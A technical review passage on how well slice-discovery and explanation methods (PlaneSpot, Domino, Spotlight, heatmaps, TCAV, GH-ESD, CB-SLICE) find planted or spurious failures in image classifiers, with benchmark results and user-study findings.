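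Comparing two searches gives, at best, a lower bound on how many features each one missed. Neural PCA showed that the neuron survey of ImageNet had missed at least 46 features, but the number that both surveys missed is unknown.

The error rate of a returned slice can't replace such a count, because these methods select images that the classifier got wrong. As in the earlier zebra example, a slice may contain only the misclassified photographs of zebras with people, so its accuracy is 0% even though the classifier gets 90% of such photographs right. A developer who collected more of these photographs might be trying to fix a problem that doesn't exist.

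### SpotCheck: planting every failure

Plumb and colleagues designed a test, SpotCheck, in which they have a complete list of failures because they create them. The images are simple drawings of squares, rectangles, circles and text, which vary in size, colour and texture. A small network, ResNet-18, is trained to tell whether a square is present. To plant a failure, the researchers choose a combination of five to seven features, such as a striped blue square with orange text on a speckled background, and give every training image with that combination the wrong label. The trained networks were right on about 99% of images without a planted combination and almost never right on images with one, so there could be few other failures.

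The scoring compares each proposed slice P with each true failure T:

precision(P, T) = |P ∩ T| / |P|.

A slice belongs to a failure if at least 80% of the slice's images are part of that failure. A method finds a failure if the slices that belong to it together cover at least 80% of the failure's images. The discovery rate is the share of true failures that a method finds, and the false discovery rate is the share of the slices it returns that belong to no true failure.

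For example, suppose a failure has 100 images and a method returns three slices, in this order:

| Slice | Images | Images from the failure | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 50 | 45 | 0.90 |
| B | 40 | 10 | 0.25 |
| C | 45 | 40 (none in A) | 0.89 |

Slices A and C belong to the failure and together cover 85 of its images, so the method has found it. B is a false discovery, so the false discovery rate is one in three. Without C, the method would have covered only 45 images and missed the failure. Pooling slices is reasonable because a person who saw "zebras with people" and "zebras without people" could work out that the problem was zebras.

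Plumb and colleagues tested four methods that search a classifier's mistakes, including their own PlaneSpot, on 100 combinations of dataset and network. Each network had one to three planted failures, and each method could return ten slices. The table's last column gives results from a later experiment with photographs.

| Method | Discovery rate, drawings | False discovery rate, drawings | Discovery rate, photographs |
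|---|---|---|---|
| PlaneSpot | 0.88 | 0.02 | 0.48 |
| Spotlight | 0.79 | 0.09 | 0.14 |
| Domino | 0.64 | 0.07 | 0.38 |
| Barlow | 0.43 | 0.03 | 0.09 |

The false discovery rates look better than they should. They leave out every case in which a method found none of the failures, even though all of its slices might have been false. They also exclude slices ranked below the last one needed to reach the discovery rate. If B had come third in the example, it would not have counted.

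All four methods found a smaller share of the failures when a network had more of them. One reason is that they merge failures. A slice drawn half from one failure and half from another has a precision of 0.5 for each, so it counts as a match for neither, even though every image in it is a real mistake. When PlaneSpot missed a failure, an average of 57% of that failure's images were in such merged slices. Plumb and colleagues looked at ten of the worst cases. In eight, they could see the failures as separate groups on PlaneSpot's two-dimensional map, but the clustering step had joined them.

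Every method except Spotlight also had more trouble finding rare failures. If each feature is present in half of the images, a combination of five features occurs in about 3% of them and a combination of seven in under 1%. All the methods had trouble when a failure depended on whether the square was in the upper or lower half of the image. PlaneSpot and Spotlight, which use the classifier's own representation of the images, were less affected by the kind of feature than Domino and Barlow, which use another network's.

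### Settings that nobody can tune without the answers

Each method has at least one setting that the user must choose. Plumb and colleagues chose theirs on 20 extra cases, where they could see which value found the most planted failures. The choice made a large difference:

| Method and setting | Discovery rate at different values |
|---|---|
| Spotlight, minimum size (share of the images) | 0.5%: 0.49; 1%: 0.88; 2%: 0.88; 4%: 0.48 |
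| Domino, weight on errors (γ) | 5: 0.48; 10: 0.72; 15: 0.70; 20: 0.60 |
| PlaneSpot, weight on confidence (w) | 0: 0.57; 0.025: 0.95; 0.05: 0.88; 0.1: 0.87 |
| Barlow, depth of the decision tree | 3: 0.07; 7: 0.36; 11: 0.48 |

A developer with a real classifier has no planted failures to use for tuning a discovery method's settings, and a poor guess could halve the discovery rate. Barlow's original trees were at most three questions deep, and that setting found almost nothing here. Spotlight's two best settings had the same average discovery rate but differed considerably in how well they found rare and common failures, so there may be no single setting that finds every failure in one network.

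### From drawings to photographs

Plumb and colleagues repeated the experiment on COCO's photographs of everyday scenes. The networks learned to detect animals, vehicles or furniture, and the planted failures were either broad ("zebras") or narrow ("elephants with people"). Planting failures was less reliable with photographs. A failure counted as learned if the network recognised at least 20 percentage points fewer of the objects inside it than outside it. In 25 of 90 cases the network did not learn all the intended failures, so the results come from the other 65.

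The researchers lowered both thresholds from 0.8 to 0.5, which makes a failure easier to find, but discovery rates still fell sharply. PlaneSpot found about half of the planted failures and Barlow fewer than one in ten. As with the drawings, the methods did worse when a network had more failures or narrower ones. Domino overtook Spotlight, partly because Domino uses CLIP, whose training images probably resemble COCO's photographs more than drawings of squares. For networks with a single broad failure, Domino also beat PlaneSpot.

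There is no false discovery rate for COCO because a network trained on photographs has failures besides the planted ones. A slice that matches no planted failure could therefore still be correct.

These planted failures are more consistent than the failures spurious features cause. A network trained on wrong labels for a combination of shapes fails on almost every image that shows it, whereas Sagawa and colleagues' ordinary network, which relied on backgrounds, still got 60% of its worst group in Waterbirds right. Failures like that network's should be harder to find than the ones in SpotCheck's drawings. Plumb and colleagues chose the unrealistic method because it worked every time, while the gentler ones they tried did not. Leaving the images out of training produced none of the intended failures in 50 attempts, and giving wrong labels to 30% of them worked in only five.

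### Domino's evaluation of itself

Eyuboglu and colleagues tested Domino on 1,235 cases built from CelebA, ImageNet, chest X-rays and recordings of brain activity. Each case had a known slice caused by a correlation, a rare subclass or wrong labels. Domino found the slice in 36% of cases, about 12 percentage points more than earlier methods. For photographs, it also had to name the slice. When a correlation caused the slice, Domino's first phrase was the slice's name or a synonym in 41% of cases, and one of its first ten phrases was right in 55%.

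The researchers also lacked a complete list of each network's failures. A real network may fail on groups other than the known one, and a method that reported those groups would seem to be wrong. They therefore built some cases with simulated predictions, in which all other errors were random, so that the known group was probably the only one to find.

Their main score, precision-at-10, is the share of the ten highest-ranked images in a slice that belong to the known group. It uses only the best-matching slice, so a method that returns one correct slice and nine false ones scores the same as one that returns only the correct slice. It also ignores how much of the group the slice covers. Plumb and colleagues add that the results are too optimistic because each of these cases has only one planted failure, and all the methods they tested did worse with two or three.

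The choice of test can reverse the ranking of methods. *Error Slice Discovery via Manifold Compactness* (2025) compares a new method with three older ones on 886 public cases from Domino's benchmark. The new method usually ranked first, followed by Domino, Spotlight and PlaneSpot. On SpotCheck's drawings, the three older methods ranked in the reverse order. In Domino's benchmark, on slices caused by a correlation, the most relevant kind here, Spotlight moved ahead of Domino, but PlaneSpot was still last. The two tests use different images, scores and numbers of failures, so it is hard to say what caused the reversal. Domino and PlaneSpot each ranked higher on the test that their own creators designed.

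Eyuboglu and colleagues warn that a tool like Domino could give developers a false sense of security. Domino's success rate is 36%, so an empty report is weak evidence that a classifier has no serious failure.

### What people conclude from a slice

A developer usually has to turn a set of images into a statement, such as "the model misses broccoli on pizza", before acting on it. Johnson, Cabrera and colleagues tested this step in *Where Does My Model Underperform?* (2023) with 15 computer science students who had some experience of machine learning. The model was a ResNet-18 trained to detect objects in COCO, and it had no planted failures.

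For each of five objects (airplanes, trains, giraffes, skis and broccoli), the researchers took the top four slices from Domino and from PlaneSpot. As a baseline, they made four random samples of images in which the model had missed the object. Each student saw 12 slices, with up to 20 images from each, and did not know which method had produced them. For each slice, the student described one group of images on which the model did badly and marked the images that matched the description.

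To check each description, the researchers then used CLIP to find other photographs of the object that might match it, and kept up to 40 that did. They counted a description as correct if the model's accuracy on these photographs was at least 20 percentage points lower than on the object in general. They found enough photographs to check 136 of the 180 descriptions.

| Source of the slice | Correct descriptions | Images that fitted the description (of 20) |
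|---|---|---|
| Random mistakes | 35% | 8.8 |
| PlaneSpot | 49% | 12.8 |
| Domino | 73% | 12.9 |

Only Domino's advantage over the random mistakes was statistically significant. Even looking through the random mistakes gave students a correct idea about a third of the time. With PlaneSpot, about half of the descriptions were wrong. The 44 unchecked descriptions had too few matching photographs, so they probably include many of the rarest groups, and the percentages are weak evidence about rare failures.

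The zebra problem was common. The number of images in a slice that fitted its description was almost unrelated to whether the description was correct (a rank correlation of 0.06). When at least 15 of the 20 images fitted, 60% of descriptions were correct, compared with 61% for all the slices from Domino and PlaneSpot. Users can therefore be misled if they trust a description because the slice's images clearly have something in common. Johnson and colleagues suspect that the methods pick out the failures within a group on which the model does fairly well overall.

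Students also disagreed about what they saw. Three students described each slice, and all three gave the same description for only 25% of the slices from the two methods. For 30%, they gave three different descriptions. Several students asked to see more of the dataset as they worked, which would have let them test an idea before writing it down. Letting users see more of the dataset seems a sensible addition to any of these tools, and it takes less work than the confirmation experiments that researchers have run on ImageNet.

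### Explanations when nobody knows what to look for

Developers can also inspect a network through explanations of its individual predictions. *Post Hoc Explanations May Be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation* (Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues, 2022) tested three types: heatmaps, which mark the pixels that matter to a prediction; TCAV, which measures how much a class depends on a concept the user supplies; and influence functions, which rank the training images by their effect on a prediction.

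The researchers trained networks on X-rays of hands and knees and on photographs of dogs. In some training sets, they added an artefact (a hospital tag, stripes or a blurred background) to every image of one class. To test whether a network relied on the artefact, they added it to images that the network had assigned to other classes. The network counted as relying on it if more than 85% of those images switched to the artefact's class. A network counted as clean only if fewer than 10% switched for each of the three artefacts.

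They compared heatmaps using a measure of visual similarity that is near 0 for unrelated images and 1 for identical ones. These are the scores for the hospital tag, using the simplest kind of heatmap:

| Comparison | Hands | Dogs |
|---|---|---|
| Network that relies on the tag, tagged images: similarity to a heatmap that marks only the tag | 0.65 | 0.71 |
| Clean network, tagged images: similarity to a heatmap that marks only the tag | 0.56 | 0.76 |
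| Network that relies on the tag and clean network, untagged images: similarity to each other | 0.37 | 0.42 |

The first row is encouraging because the heatmaps mostly mark the tag when users suspect it and choose images that contain it. But the second row shows that heatmaps also mark the tag when the network doesn't use it. On the dog photographs, the clean network's heatmaps matched the tag slightly better than those of the network that relied on it, so a user could easily reject a sound network.

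The third row represents a user who doesn't know about the tag and has only ordinary images. Adebayo and colleagues conclude that heatmaps give this user no useful warning. The scores alone don't quite establish that, because a similarity of 0.37 is weak by their own rule of thumb, so the two networks' heatmaps do differ. But a user normally has only one network and no clean copy to compare it with.

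TCAV gave fewer false alarms. It detected the tag and the stripes when users supplied them as concepts, but when users left out the tag, the results for the two kinds of network looked the same. Neither TCAV nor the heatmaps reliably detected the blur, even when the researchers tested for it.

In another experiment, 200 people rated how likely they were to recommend a dog-breed classifier, from 1 ("definitely not") to 5 ("definitely"). About half had trained a machine-learning model before. When the classifier relied on an artefact and participants had not been told about possible artefacts, the median rating was 4 without an explanation and 3 with each type of explanation. The explanations made people somewhat more cautious, but not enough to reject the classifier. The median fell below 3 only among people who had been told about possible artefacts and used TCAV.

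This result applies less directly to surveys such as *Salient ImageNet*. They use heatmaps only to show what a neuron responds to, because the neuron's weight and activity already show that it contributes to the class. The false alarms in the second row come from using heatmaps to decide whether the network relies on a feature.

### A partial reply: the information is there

Cardozo, Islas Montero and colleagues (2022), in *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)*, argue that explanations contain more information than people can see in them. They trained 100 networks with an artefact and 100 without, then trained another classifier to tell from an explanation which kind of network it came from. The score is this classifier's accuracy on explanations from networks not used in its training, so a score of 0.5 means the explanations contain no usable information.

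All three types of explanation scored above 0.5 on two datasets of simple shapes. Heatmaps scored 0.72 to 0.83 on one dataset and at least 0.99 on the second. On the second, the classifier was almost always right even for images that lacked the artefact and belonged to a class that had never had it. The researchers saw nothing in those heatmaps that would help a person do the same.

They also question the similarity measure that Adebayo and colleagues used. In a test with invented heatmaps, those that marked a known artefact perfectly scored 1.000, but pure noise scored 0.965. The measure may work better on real X-rays, but small differences between its scores deserve little trust.

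However, these scores don't provide a way to discover unknown features. Cardozo and colleagues trained a separate classifier for each artefact, using explanations from 70 networks that had the artefact and 70 that did not. Anyone who could prepare those networks would already know what to look for. The result shows that relying on an artefact detectably changes a network's explanations, at least for simple shapes, but nobody has shown that users can detect those changes without knowing the artefact first.

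### Have newer methods faced such tests?

*GH-ESD* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) introduced a test that resembles SpotCheck but uses real photographs. The researchers ran several object detectors on about 12,000 images, and three experts defined 21 kinds of failure from the detectors' mistakes, such as bicycles partly hidden by a person. Annotators then spent 1,500 hours matching mistakes to these definitions, a total that includes work on a parallel set for segmentation. The researchers replaced every wrong prediction that had not been matched to a definition with the correct answer. This made the experts' list complete, so false finds can be counted.

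Their own method, GH-ESD, uses language models to propose descriptions of possible failures. It scores how well every object fits each description, including objects the detector got right, and keeps a description only if mistakes become more common as the fit improves. This guards directly against the zebra problem. They compared it with HiBug2, which labels objects with tags and searches for tag combinations with many errors.

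| Method | Slices returned | Share that matched a real failure | Share of real failures found |
|---|---|---|---|
| GH-ESD | 102 | 74% | 90% |
| HiBug2 | 3,666 | 36% | 71% |

By this count, about a quarter of GH-ESD's slices were false, and a user of HiBug2 would have to read more than 2,300 irrelevant ones. These numbers need some caution because Gemini 2.5 Pro judged whether a slice matched a failure, and GH-ESD uses the same model to write its descriptions. Many of the failures also have nothing to do with spurious features. For example, a dumpster that looks like a truck is hard to recognise.

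Most other recent comparisons test only whether a method recovers a feature the researchers already know, and the results depend heavily on the test conditions. Zhang and colleagues report a perfect precision-at-10 for Domino on Waterbirds. Konforti, Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues (2026), in *CB-SLICE*, report 0.53 for an ordinary network. They made the test more realistic by drawing the validation images from the training set, where counterexamples are rare, instead of from the balanced official set. They also chose the number of slices with a rule that needs no group labels. These changes probably explain much of the difference, although the networks may have differed too.

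Konforti and colleagues also looked beyond the top ten images. In the Domino slices that best matched the two known groups, only 5% of all images belonged to those groups, so a user who kept scrolling would see mostly unrelated pictures.

Konforti and colleagues' own method, CB-SLICE, works on concept bottleneck models, which predict concepts such as "medium size" and then use only those to choose a class. It reached a precision-at-10 of 0.78 or 0.83 on Waterbirds, depending on how they trained the model. CB-SLICE receives only misclassified images, and the known groups are probably common among those, which gives it an advantage over methods that sort through all the images. It also returns slices that match no known group, such as landbirds that the model calls waterbirds because it gets the concept "medium size" wrong. There is no list to compare these slices with, so Konforti and colleagues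 assess them only by looking at examples and report no rate of false finds.

The same is true of the precision-at-10 test in *ConceptScope*, which measures whether the method can retrieve images with a planted context. Vitry and colleagues are an exception because they counted their gradient method's false alarms on networks that had no colour shortcut to learn.

Konforti and colleagues also address the tuning problem. On a set of paired handwritten digits, their training loss levelled off between five and ten slices, the same range in which scores based on the true groups stopped improving. A developer could therefore use the loss to choose the number of slices without knowing those groups, though one artificial dataset is little evidence that this works elsewhere. Neither they nor Zhang and colleagues asked people to draw conclusions from the slices, so it is unknown whether users of the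 newer methods would be right more often than students using Domino, who were right 73% of the time.
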